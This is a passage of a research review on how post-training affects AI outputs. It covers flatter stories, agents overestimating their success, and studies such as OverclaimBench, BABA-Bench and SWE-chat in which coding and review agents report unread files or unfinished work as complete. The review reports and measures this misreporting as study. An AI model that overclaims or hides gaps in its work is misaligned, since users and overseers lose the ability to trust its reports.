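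The estimates are better evidence for the direction of this effect than for its size. Zhang and colleagues measured the average probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole text. They also matched the answers only on correctness, so the more predictable ones may have been clearer or better organised. The bias is towards familiar endings, which need not be tidy, so in a genre where stories usually end in ruin, it would make such endings more common.

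Models still seem able to write varied stories after preference training. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for five responses with a probability for each, instead of one response, the models' creative writing became 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse.

Human preference for familiar text can't directly explain what happened in Olmo's preference stage, because the preferences came from other models. But model judges may have a similar preference. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites one study in which judges favoured text they found easy to predict, regardless of who wrote it, and another in which a judge of creative writing preferred a style typical of AI. In the paper's own experiments, post-training made a model's writing more predictable but barely increased its preference for predictable text when judging, so the two may have different causes.

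Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, looked for the source of a more specific habit, the reuse of the same names, occupations and settings. They sent each of five bare requests, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times to each of four small models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, among them "Elias", "Mara", "clockmaker" and "librarian". More than half featured a lighthouse. "Elias" appeared about 900 times as often in the stories as in a collection of contemporary novels.

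They then searched Olmo 3's training data. The 11 words were rare in the web text, and only about 4% of the stories used in post-training contained any of them. The share rose from stage to stage:

| Stage | Stories in the data | Stories with any of the 11 words |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| Preference training | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

Hamilton and Mimno suggest that small datasets combined with powerful training methods can have a disproportionate effect, as the amplification formula would predict. But about 70% of the stories with these words were in the imitation data. In the preference pairs, they counted only the preferred answers. Training responds to the difference between the two answers, so if the rejected ones had just as many lighthouses, the pairs would do little to make the model write about them more often. Hamilton and Mimno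 also did not retrain a model without these stories. They guess that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the post-training stories, and leaves harmless lighthouse keepers as the safe choice. All of this evidence concerns names, jobs and places, so it does not show whether preference training makes endings tidier.

### Imitation, length, prompts and readers

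Imitation data could explain a good part of the flatness. Janus's *Mysteries of mode collapse* first blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for the nearly identical answers that text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, gave to odd questions. According to a later correction, OpenAI had not trained the model that way. A follow-up, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), found more of the problem in text-davinci-002, which it describes as trained by imitation, than in its successor, which was trained with RLHF.

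Imitation training doesn't always narrow a model's output, though. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that it can raise or lower diversity towards that of the training examples, depending on the model and the data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which imitation training preserved variety and DPO reduced it, though the figures it quotes are for factual questions. Olmo's results fit an account in which imitation training and the new prompt removed most of the conflict, and preference training removed much of the surprise and variety.

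Length accounted for much of the gap between *New Yorker* and AI stories in the 100-Endings test, but it is a weaker explanation for the differences between Olmo's stages. Li and colleagues asked for continuations as long as the human ones but capped them at 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words), although the longest human ones ran to nearly 3,000 words. The final model's continuations of *New Yorker* stories averaged 642 words, while the human ones averaged 875. Still, adjusting for the number of sentences barely changed the results for conflict, neutral narration and topic shifts. Average length also fell only from 732 to 670 words across the preference stage, too little to explain why surprise fell by half.

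The prompt matters more for endings than for emotions. Telling a model to bring a story "to its conclusion" in a set number of words encourages it to resolve the plot, while an author submitting to the *New Yorker* can end a story wherever seems right. All three trained versions of Olmo received this instruction, so it can't explain the differences between them, but it could explain part of the gap between their stories and the human ones. Giving the trained models the same openings with an instruction to leave the central conflict unresolved would show whether they can do so when asked.

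Another possibility is that readers like closure, in which case preference training would be giving people what they choose. Readers in these experiments never chose between resolved and unresolved versions of the same story, so the strength of any such preference is unknown. Even a real preference for closure would not justify exaggerating it. Raters who pick the hug in 73% of comparisons still pick the parting in 27%, but a model trained with a β of 0.5 would write the parting only 12% of the time. The reward model scores each story on its own, so a reunion gets the same score however many the model has already written.

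## Do models expect their plans to work too often?

Agents overestimate their chances of success on hard coding and command-line tasks, often by a wide margin. They also tend to underestimate the tokens and other resources a task will use, but overestimate how many minutes it will take. Few researchers seem to have examined whether the plans models write allow for failure.

A plan can be good in one of these respects and poor in another. The museum's planner could correctly estimate that the ten-week move had only a 40% chance of finishing on time and still schedule no spare days.

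### The stated chance of success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three leading coding models of the time on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. This is a set of difficult software repairs, which on average need changes to about four files. For each task, a second agent running on the same model estimated the chance that the first would succeed. The researchers asked for estimates at three points:

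1. Before the attempt, the second agent could read the code but not change or run it.
2. During the attempt, it saw the work so far, at 25, 50 and 75% of the steps.
3. After the attempt, it saw the finished patch (the proposed change to the code). In one version of this test, its instructions were to look for bugs before giving a number.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
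| Tasks solved | 35% | 27% | 22% |
| Predicted before the attempt | 70% | 64% | 99% |
| Predicted at 75% of the steps | 47% | 17% | 67% |
| Predicted after the attempt | 73% | 61% | 77% |
| Predicted after looking for bugs | 61% | 47% | 62% |

The errors were mostly overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful tasks were below 30%.

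The Brier score shows how costly such errors are. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. Suppose Gemini had given every task a 77% chance. The error would be 0.23 on the 22% of tasks it solved and 0.77 on the rest:

0.22 × 0.23² + 0.78 × 0.77² ≈ 0.47

A constant forecast of 22% would do much better:

0.22 × 0.78² + 0.78 × 0.22² ≈ 0.17

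Neither forecast separates easy tasks from hard ones, so the whole difference in their scores comes from overconfidence. Even answering "50%" every time would score 0.25. Gemini's actual estimates after the attempt scored 0.65, which is worse than the constant 77%. They varied from task to task with almost no relation to the outcome, which only added error.

### Before, during and after the attempt

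A model can be overconfident on average and still give riskier tasks lower estimates of success. Kaddour and colleagues measured how well models do this using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives 0.5. Estimates made before the attempt scored 0.62 for GPT, 0.64 for Claude and 0.53 for Gemini. Estimates made afterwards scored 0.58, 0.55 and 0.51, respectively.

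So all three models did slightly better before they had seen any solution. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant, and the result needs a larger test. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws the model's attention away from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the attempt, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success and identified a name it could not look up as the biggest risk. After seeing a tidy patch, it estimated an 82% chance, but the patch failed.

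Claude became too pessimistic partway through the attempt. Its average estimate of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, well below its real success rate, then rose to 61% once the patch was complete. The lower estimates were no better than the earlier ones at predicting which tasks would succeed, because they fell slightly further on the tasks that did. The estimates may partly depend on how finished the work looks, though the study did not test that explanation.

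Telling reviewers to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 points. On one task, where the patch ultimately failed, the ordinary reviewer judged the one-line addition sensible and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% because it found that another part of the program would still leave out the new field. For GPT, however, the instruction lowered estimates by about the same amount on successes and failures, so a simple statistical correction could have worked better. For Claude and Gemini, estimates fell further on failures, which suggests that the reviewers had found real problems, but neither difference is statistically significant. The method costs about twice as much per task.

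Asking a second agent may give different results from asking the agent doing the work. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) asked the working agent for a new estimate after every tool call on 499 software repairs. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten models, became much less overconfident. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so who made the estimate is only one possible reason their results differ.

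To test whether models act on the probabilities they state, Barkan and colleagues offered them a series of nine coding contracts, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose the contracts so that the model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each one. Given their estimates, the models accepted or declined contracts roughly as a rational agent would, but the estimates were too high. After each accepted contract, the model learned whether it had succeeded. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 became choosier and earned more, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. At the end, every model still estimated its average chance of success at above 50%.

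### A newer test on terminal tasks

In October 2026, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, published a similar test of work in a computer terminal, such as configuring systems and repairing code. Each model saw only the task description and gave a probability, five times per task. The researchers compared the average with the model's success rate over as many as 32 attempts, which is much more reliable than a single try. Overconfidence is in percentage points:

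| | Solved, easier set | Overconfidence | Solved, harder set | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 | 62% | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 | 32% | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 | 22% | 41 |

GLM-5.2 is a large model with openly available weights, and the other two are small enough to run on a consumer device. Adding each model's overconfidence to its success rate on the easier set gives average forecasts of about 86%, 77% and 80%. The models therefore made similar forecasts despite their very different abilities, and the strongest looks best calibrated largely because it solved more tasks. On one task in the harder set, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both gave themselves an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

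All three models lowered their forecasts on the harder set, but not by enough. Even GLM-5.2's Brier score of 0.21 on the easier set is no better than the 0.20 it would have gotten by forecasting 73% every time.

### Time and effort

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested how well five models predict the resources a task will use. There were four environments: a box-pushing puzzle, questions that need several searches, software repairs and a simulated warehouse. Each model first did the task with no limit on resources. The researchers then replayed the run, stopping at each turn to ask the same model either to estimate a range for the resources still needed or to say that the task was impossible. The resources were mostly tokens, though the warehouse also used money, weeks and storage space.

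When the ranges missed the true value, they were too low more often than too high in all 20 combinations of model and environment. The weaker models tended to be more optimistic. Because Lin and colleagues counted every estimate, long runs that never reached a solution may account for part of the result.

The models were also slow to predict failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget was used, and this figure dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the budget. Stopping a run at the first "impossible" would still have saved 28 to 64% of the tokens used on failed runs, depending on the model, but it would have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points.

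Forecasts of time erred in the opposite direction. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked three agents how many minutes they would need for each of 222 tasks, then timed them in separate runs with no time limit:

| | Forecasts that were too high | Median forecast | Median running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 15 min | 6 min |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 15 min | 10 min |
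| Fable 5.1 | 63% | 15 min | 13 min |

People usually make the opposite mistake and underestimate how long their own tasks will take. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy, which Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross explored in a 1994 paper. The token estimates in *BAGEN* resemble it, but the time estimates in *AgentTime* are too high.

The unit could explain part of this difference. A language model has no internal clock, and its speed depends on the computers that run it. It may have learned how long tasks take largely from text about people, who work more slowly. The agents partly allowed for this. In a preliminary study, the earlier Fable 5 estimated that a skilled human would need about four times as long as it would.

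A forecast can also look too high because the agent stopped too soon. *AgentTime* measures running time until the agent decides to finish, whether or not it has done the job properly. Suppose the contracts agent forecast twenty minutes for forty contracts, but opened only twenty and stopped after ten minutes. Its forecast would count as a 100% overestimate, even though the full job would have taken twenty minutes. Comparing forecasts only with runs that solved the task would remove much of this problem.

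### What written plans leave out

A plan can look safe at every step and still be likely to fail. If each of the ten steps in the museum's plan has a 90% chance of working once the earlier ones have worked, the chance that all ten do is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

The reopening party would happen on schedule about one time in three. A reader who checked each step separately could find nothing wrong.

Fallbacks make a plan more likely to work. Suppose the museum has a second haulage firm in reserve, which turns up nine times in ten when the first one doesn't. The chance that a lorry comes rises from 90% to 99%. If every step had a fallback this good, the whole plan would work 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, of the time. The calculation assumes that the fallback and the original have no weakness in common, but a snowstorm could stop both firms.

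Few studies have looked for such fallbacks in models' plans. The closest is probably *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), which covers mission analysis, a stage of US military planning. Before anyone chooses a course of action, the staff sets out the tasks, limits, assumptions and risks, and the decisions the commander will face. The benchmark has ten invented crises, each with ten to twelve documents, some of them incomplete or contradictory. Experts wrote 1,257 yes-or-no requirements, which another model used to grade briefs by 20 models.

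The best model met 62% of the requirements. About 60% of the pooled failures were plain omissions, and under 2% were incorrect or unsupported statements, although a keyword search did this sorting and left 28% of failures unclassified. These are the shares of required points that the briefs covered, for the parts most relevant to failure:

| Part of the brief | Required points covered |
|---|---|
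| Constraints | 72% |
| Risk | 46% |
| Assumptions | 42% |
| Decision points | 38% |
| Information the commander needs | 31% |

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues conclude that models describe a situation much better than they anticipate the decisions it will force. But coverage across the whole benchmark was also about 46%, so the models did not neglect risk in particular. They did worse on the points where a commander would have to change course. In one brief, Claude Opus 5 asked whether an aircraft carrier group would be available, but did not connect the answer to the decision that depended on it.

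The briefs also treated some open questions as settled, which is close to premature resolution as this reference defines it. The rubric lists specific mistakes, such as presenting an unconfirmed report as fact. In the section on known facts, the models made 44% of the listed mistakes, though graders agreed less about mistakes than about missing points.

No human planners wrote briefs for comparison, so nobody knows whether they would have left out less. The 3,000-word limit also lowered the models' scores. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 0.485 to 0.563 when the researchers removed the limit. The prompt named every part of the analysis, including risk and assumptions, so the results don't show what a model would write if a user simply asked for a plan.

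Other studies test shorter plans that a program can check. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) gave four models problems needing 2 to 30 actions and warned them that some were impossible. They rarely identified the impossible ones. When they could inspect the current state before acting, they tended not to, and the actions they chose were sometimes dangerous or could not work. In *Hell or High Water* (2025), agents whose tool stopped working could not reliably find another way to do the task, even when they got an error message that the tool was unavailable. That study left out the most advanced commercial models of its time, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

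Like the bug-hunting reviewers, models making plans can foresee more problems when a prompt makes them look. In *SIMMER* (2026), prompting GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to think through the consequences of each action in turn cut hidden failures in their plans by 69 to 72%. A general instruction to criticise and revise the plan helped less.

### Does post-training cause the optimism?

Nobody seems to have asked a model to estimate its chances of success on the same tasks before and after each stage of training. The closest evidence is on whether models are calibrated when they answer questions, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

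Much of this evidence suggests that post-training makes models overconfident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which models' probabilities were well calibrated after text prediction but significantly less so after imitation and preference training. It also cites a 2025 finding that reward models often favour confident answers whether or not they are right. Training against such a reward model could amplify a slight preference for confidence.

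*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed open models from the Llama and Mistral families through successive stages of training. Preference training and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks increased the number of confident errors, by as much as 13.7 times. But a confident wrong answer to a question is different from a bad forecast about an hour of work. A model could assign high confidence to every line of its patch and still correctly predict that such patches usually fail.

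Calibration also depends on the training method. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained one small model in several ways on the same data. Imitation produced good calibration, while DPO and reinforcement learning made it worse. The DPO result may not carry over to ordinary preference training, because the rejected answer in each pair was blank for the mathematics and trivia questions. Such pairs teach a model to prefer any answer to a blank one, but teach it little about when its answer might be wrong. The model had also already been post-trained before the experiment.

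*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) provides some evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning causes overconfidence. The starting model was already close to 100% confident in most of its decisions, and reinforcement learning barely changed that, while imitation training improved calibration. If the starting model had already been through post-training, the overconfidence could still have come from that earlier stage. Reinforcement learning also doesn't have to encourage overconfidence, since a grader can reward calibrated forecasts.

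The terminal tasks allow one comparison of forecasts before and after further training, between Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, a version trained further for terminal work. On the easier set, Tmax-9B was overconfident by 22 points, compared with 38 for the original. Most of the improvement came from solving more tasks, since its success rate was 13 points higher and its average forecast only about 3 points lower.

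A simpler explanation is that weak models are overconfident because they can't predict their own mistakes. Predicting that a repair will break another part of the program, for example, requires understanding that part. The results for GLM-5.2 and the weaker models in *BAGEN* fit this explanation. In Barkan and colleagues' first experiment, the Claude models fit it too, since their overconfidence fell steadily as their general ability rose, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

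This account does not easily explain why the error is toward overconfidence. A model that could not tell good patches from bad ones, but had an accurate estimate of its 22% success rate on such tasks, should predict 22% each time. To predict 77%, it must also overestimate its overall success rate. Researchers may contribute to that mistake by choosing tasks that are difficult for models. If an agent succeeds at most of what ordinary users ask, 77% could be a reasonable first guess, and it would look overconfident only on a harder set of tasks.

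In Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment, the models could see their own results, yet after eight contracts their average forecasts for the ninth were still too high. This makes it harder to attribute all of the overconfidence to the choice of tasks. Weakness at the task doesn't fully explain it either, because counting recent failures is much easier than writing the code. The experiment tested only finished models, so it can't show whether text prediction or post-training made them slow to learn from failure.

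## How often do agents report unfinished work as finished in tests?

In a test built to measure false reports of completion, agents left at least one file unopened in about two thirds of their reviews. In about four fifths of those incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed the review was complete or didn't mention the gap. The tasks were large and tedious, so the rates don't apply to ordinary work. Agents also made many false claims of completion in other tests, but in one of those tests some agents finished the task and never reported it.

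### Five reviews and four verdicts

OverclaimBench, a test by Smyth and colleagues, has five tasks. In each one, an agent receives a folder of files and has to write a one-page brief. The researchers planted defects in the files and recorded which lines an agent would have to read to find each one.

| Task | Files | Planted defects | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 | The service stores full card numbers |
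| Review of cloud settings | 100 | 1 | A fraud alarm triggers no response |
| Release check for a payments service | 221 | 4 | A batch request checks permission for the first account only |
| Vetting of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 | A proof step is wrong |
| Planning from a software team's backlog | 519 | 3 | A backup job fails but logs success |

The agent can finish every task in this test, whereas other researchers have broken an agent's tools to see whether it admits failure. The files for each task fit into the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of every commercial model tested. The prompt also asks the agent to describe how it scoped its review, so an agent that doesn't mention unread files hasn't fully answered the request.

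Eight commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI ran in their makers' command-line programs. Four open-weight models ran in Anthropic's program, Claude Code. Each model did each task 20 times, but Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code. There were 1,140 runs in total.

A program first checks which files reached the model, using the lenient rule that one unique line from a file is enough. If every file passes, the verdict is "all files touched". Otherwise another model, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the agent's final message, its saved report and the list of untouched files. It then chooses between an omission, an overclaim and an admission, which discloses the gap. Smyth and colleagues count omissions and overclaims as misleading.

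When they repeated this judgement eight times for each incomplete run, all eight verdicts agreed in 91% of cases. Most of the disagreements were between omission and overclaim, which hardly affects the total for misleading reports. Repetition tests whether the judge is consistent, but not whether a person would agree with it.

### One task, three reports

In the release check, the agent has to decide whether a payments service is ready to ship. In one run, Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of the 221 files and found three of the four planted defects. It then overclaimed by telling the user that it had read all 221 modules, "not a sample". The fourth defect, a running balance that ignores whether money is coming in or going out, was in one of the 46 files it never opened.

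In another run of the same task, the same model opened 167 files. It wrote that it had read about 100 files in full, chosen for the risk they posed to money and permissions, and had only searched the other 120 or so for particular problems. The model disclosed that it had not read every file in full, but its review was worse. It had read all four files with planted defects and reported only two of the defects.

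GPT-5.6-terra opened 136 files and reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". That was true, but compiling a file doesn't show the model what is in it, and the report didn't mention the 85 unopened files. Checking each sentence for errors would not reveal this omission.

Smyth and colleagues chose these examples partly because the wording makes the verdict obvious, so other runs may be harder to classify.

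### The rates, and the spread between models

Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 of the 1,140 runs, or 67.9%. They overclaimed in 52.8% of these incomplete reviews and didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%, so 80.4% were misleading (the figures are rounded). They admitted the gap in the other 19.6%. Agents misled the user in about 55% of all runs, complete or not.

In this table, the last three columns are shares of each model's incomplete reviews:

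| Model | Incomplete reviews | Overclaimed | Omitted the gap | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58% | 8% | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 74% | 9% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% | 85% |
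| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 63% | 22% | 85% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 34% | 56% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 96% |

Grok-4.6 made by far the fewest explicit false claims, but it didn't mention the unfinished work in two thirds of its incomplete reviews. Claude Opus 5 always addressed the unfinished work, either admitting it or denying it. A ranking based only on explicit false claims would put Grok first and Opus well down the list.

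Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and wrote that it had read all 240 in full, a claim that losing track of a few files can't explain.

The one-line rule also makes some reviews look more thorough than they were. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. In one run, GPT-5.6-sol read 57% of the lines in a set of proofs but told the user it had read all 240. That run still counts as complete.

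### What the agents missed

Agents that touched every file missed 32.4% of the planted defects. Agents that didn't mention the gap in their reviews missed 42.0%, and agents that overclaimed missed 58.2%. Agents that admitted their reviews were incomplete missed the most, 76.8%, but many of those admissions came from the proof task, where the defects were hard to spot.

So the missed defects came from unread files, not from the false claims. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the evidence for it had reached them, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. Overclaims do harm by hiding the risk of missed defects from the user. In one of the admissions, Claude Opus 5 named 113 unread proofs as the main gap in its review. A user who knows this can give those proofs to somebody else, but has no reason to if they believe the agent read everything.

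Agents also made false claims about files they had opened. Smyth and colleagues gave a model one faulty proof on its own and asked for the usual sign-off. In the runs where the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct form without noting the change. It also wrote that every step was justified, although the faulty step was the only one with no justification. They suggest the model may have recognised a familiar argument instead of checking the one on the page. None of the four verdicts would reveal the false claim, because the model had opened the file.

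### Splitting the reading between subagents

Some agents can hand parts of a job to subagents, which are separate model sessions that report back to the main one. To test whether this helps, Smyth and colleagues ran the five tasks another 1,200 times with six Claude and GPT models. They required subagents in half the runs and forbade them in the rest.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
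|---|---|---|
| Files touched, average per run | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports, share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, share of all runs | 46% | 31% |

Users were better off with subagents overall, since they got more thorough reviews and fewer misleading reports. But when a review was still incomplete, the report was more likely to be misleading, and the number of admissions that work was unfinished fell from 66 to 12. The rise in the rate of misleading reports was statistically significant for the Claude models. The GPT models had little room for an increase because they were already misleading in more than 90% of their incomplete reviews.

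The incomplete reviews in the two conditions may not be comparable. An agent that does all the reading itself has evidence in its context of what it skipped, but if a subagent skips two files, the main agent may have no evidence of it. Anthropic acknowledges in its Opus 5 documentation that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. Some of these false reports could therefore be failures to check a subagent's work rather than misreports of the agent's own work, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

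### How far the rates carry

Smyth and colleagues warn against applying their rates to all agent work. They used only five tasks. They also made the folders large and spread the evidence across many files, partly because simpler material did not reliably produce the behaviour. A user who asks an agent to read three files may seldom see it. They developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which could have biased the results against Anthropic's models, though Opus 5 still had the lowest share of misleading reports.

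Results were more mixed in a November 2026 test of newer models. In *MExAS*, Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026) asked agents to search collections of up to about 145,000 documents for every one that met a condition, such as every medical paper reporting a certain drug reaction. Agents running OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Astra found 63% and 70% of the right documents on average, and in 184 of their 200 runs the final message never acknowledged that the search was not exhaustive. Claude Opus 5.5 found 82%. In 72 of its 100 runs, it warned that the results might be incomplete, and in another 27 it acknowledged a narrower limitation.

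The OpenAI agents mostly wrote programs that scanned the documents for patterns, so they had searched documents that the model itself never read. Their failure to warn the user is closer to an omission than to an overclaim. Still, the difference between the two companies' agents is large, and it shows that an agent can warn the user when its search is incomplete.

### Stopping with requirements unmet

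Agents that answer questions by searching the web often stop before they have checked everything the question asks for. In *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 215 questions, each with at least three separate requirements. A question might ask for a singer who was born in a certain city, won a certain prize and acted in a film. An answer is "underverified" if the agent's search results leave at least one requirement unsupported, even if the answer is correct.

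The best of the specially trained agents, Tongyi DeepResearch, gave underverified answers to 52% of the questions, and the worst did so for 95%. Tongyi got 57% of the questions right, but about a third of those answers were underverified. The model gpt-oss-120b tracked the evidence for each requirement, and human checkers found its labels for underverified answers to be 93% accurate.

Ko and colleagues sort the failures into four patterns, which can occur together:

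- The agent asserts that a requirement is met without any evidence.
- It overlooks evidence that a requirement is not met.
- It repeats searches that turn up nothing new, then gives up and answers.
- It stops without ever addressing a requirement.

The researchers call all of this "illusory completion" and describe the agents as believing that the task is done. The last pattern doesn't show such a belief, because the agent wrote nothing about whether it had met the requirement. An agent that has to answer may also give its best guess without claiming to have checked everything.

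Poor record-keeping seems to explain part of the problem. Ko and colleagues gave agents a running list of which requirements the evidence supported. With the list, an agent built on gpt-oss-120b cut its share of underverified answers from 76.3% to 49.8% and raised its accuracy from 39.1% to 50.7%, in slightly fewer steps. Making the same agent search for longer cut underverified answers almost as much, to 52.9%, but raised accuracy by only about two points. The list hardly helped Tongyi, whose share of underverified answers fell only from 52.1% to 51.4%.

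Shopping agents can stop even sooner. In the hardest part of *CAVEAT* (2026), the best product was deep in the search results. GPT-5.6-Sol stopped on page 1 of 88 in all 50 of its failed runs and bought a product that met the basic requirements but was not the best.

Agents also stop early when the job is a series of actions. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) simulates 47 cases in which an agent helps a patient get care, for example by finding out which insurer pays for a walker and then ordering it. Fourteen models made 1,974 attempts and left 1,053 incomplete. In 71% of the incomplete attempts, the agent itself closed the case with required work unfinished. Only 219 attempts reached the limit of 150 actions.

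Reviewers who didn't know whether each attempt had succeeded then labelled the agents' closing summaries. Of the 717 summaries that clearly claimed completion, 233 (32%) were false successes. These made up about 22% of the incomplete attempts, far below the 52.8% in OverclaimBench. Many other summaries reported a mix of finished and unfinished work. The first two reviewers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.48), so the exact figures are uncertain.

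Claims of completion from Claude Opus 5 were true 88% of the time, compared with only 30% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku isn't necessarily that much less honest, because it also had far less finished work to report. It reached every required outcome in 14% of its attempts, compared with 82% for Opus.

*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports results from one agent program running the model Kimi K3. The agent failed 45 tasks in a computer terminal and wrote a final report for 35 of them. In all 35, it claimed to have verified every requirement. In three cases, the agent had noticed a discrepancy but attributed it to something other than the work it was submitting, such as a defect in its own test code.

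*AgentSWE* (2026), in which coding agents build other agents, checked both claims of completion and admissions of partial work or failure. In this small sample, the records contradicted nine claims of completion and none of the 21 admissions. A study of failed tasks alone couldn't show that agents lean towards reporting success, because it would miss any agent that succeeded but reported failure.

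### Finished work that goes unreported

Some agents make the opposite error. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models in simulated houses on tasks such as finding an object or switching on a lamp. The agent sees one first-person picture per step and gets no signal that an action has worked. It must end by sending a report, such as "success" or "off", before it runs out of steps. The test, called VIGIL, scores the state of the house separately from the report.

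Doubao-Seed-1.8 reached the goal in 40.4% of 1,000 episodes and InternVL3.5-38B in 39.9%. Doubao both reached the goal and reported it correctly in 37.1% of episodes, but InternVL did so in only 17.4%. InternVL never sent a report in 201 of the 399 episodes where it met the goal. In most of those 201, it kept moving around the house.

Other models reported success too readily. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, sent a false report in 69.9% of all episodes, and GPT-5.4 did so in 54.0%. Across the ten models that Chen and colleagues analysed in detail, between 65 and 88% of the false claims of success came when the agent had made no measurable progress. The agent may have misjudged the scene or used the report to end the episode, and the test results don't distinguish between the two.

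These results are evidence against a bias towards declaring success that all models share. A model with that bias would not switch on a lamp and then move away without reporting success. InternVL didn't end those 201 episodes, so they don't show a bias towards reporting failure either. The evidence better fits a narrower claim, that many current agents overstate what they have done when they write a final report on incomplete work. VIGIL doesn't refute that claim, because most of its models are older or smaller than those in OverclaimBench and its reports are single verdicts rather than written accounts.

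Agents also fail to stop outside simulated houses. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents kept querying a broken source after judging its results useless. When the researchers told the agents their limit and doubled it from 8 actions to 16, the agents typically answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth and were no more successful. The limit affected when these agents stopped more than the evidence did.

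Chen and colleagues also tested whether better information would fix the reports. After each action, they told the agent whether an object was out of reach or something was blocking its path. Gemini 3.1 Pro already reported fairly reliably, and the share of episodes it finished and correctly reported rose by 13 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 points, but episodes with no report rose by 8.5 points, and episodes it finished and correctly reported rose by only 0.9. InternVL failed to report about as often as before.

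## How often does it happen in everyday use?

In a sample of work reports from real programming sessions, more than a third contained at least one false or unsupported claim. Almost all the evidence on everyday use comes from programming, because some developers publish the logs of their sessions with coding agents. Nobody seems to have similarly checked agents that do office work or shopping for real users.

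### False claims in ordinary work reports

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 500 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of logs that developers agreed to make public. They took one report from each session that had any. After dropping reports that were out of scope or that they couldn't classify, they had 435. One author compared the claims in each report with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another verified the labels. A claim counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what they supported, but the absence of a test was not enough on its own.

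Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) had at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 had three or more. The accuracy figures that Yang and colleagues give for their automatic checker imply that roughly 480 of the 2,356 individual claims, about a fifth, were unfaithful.

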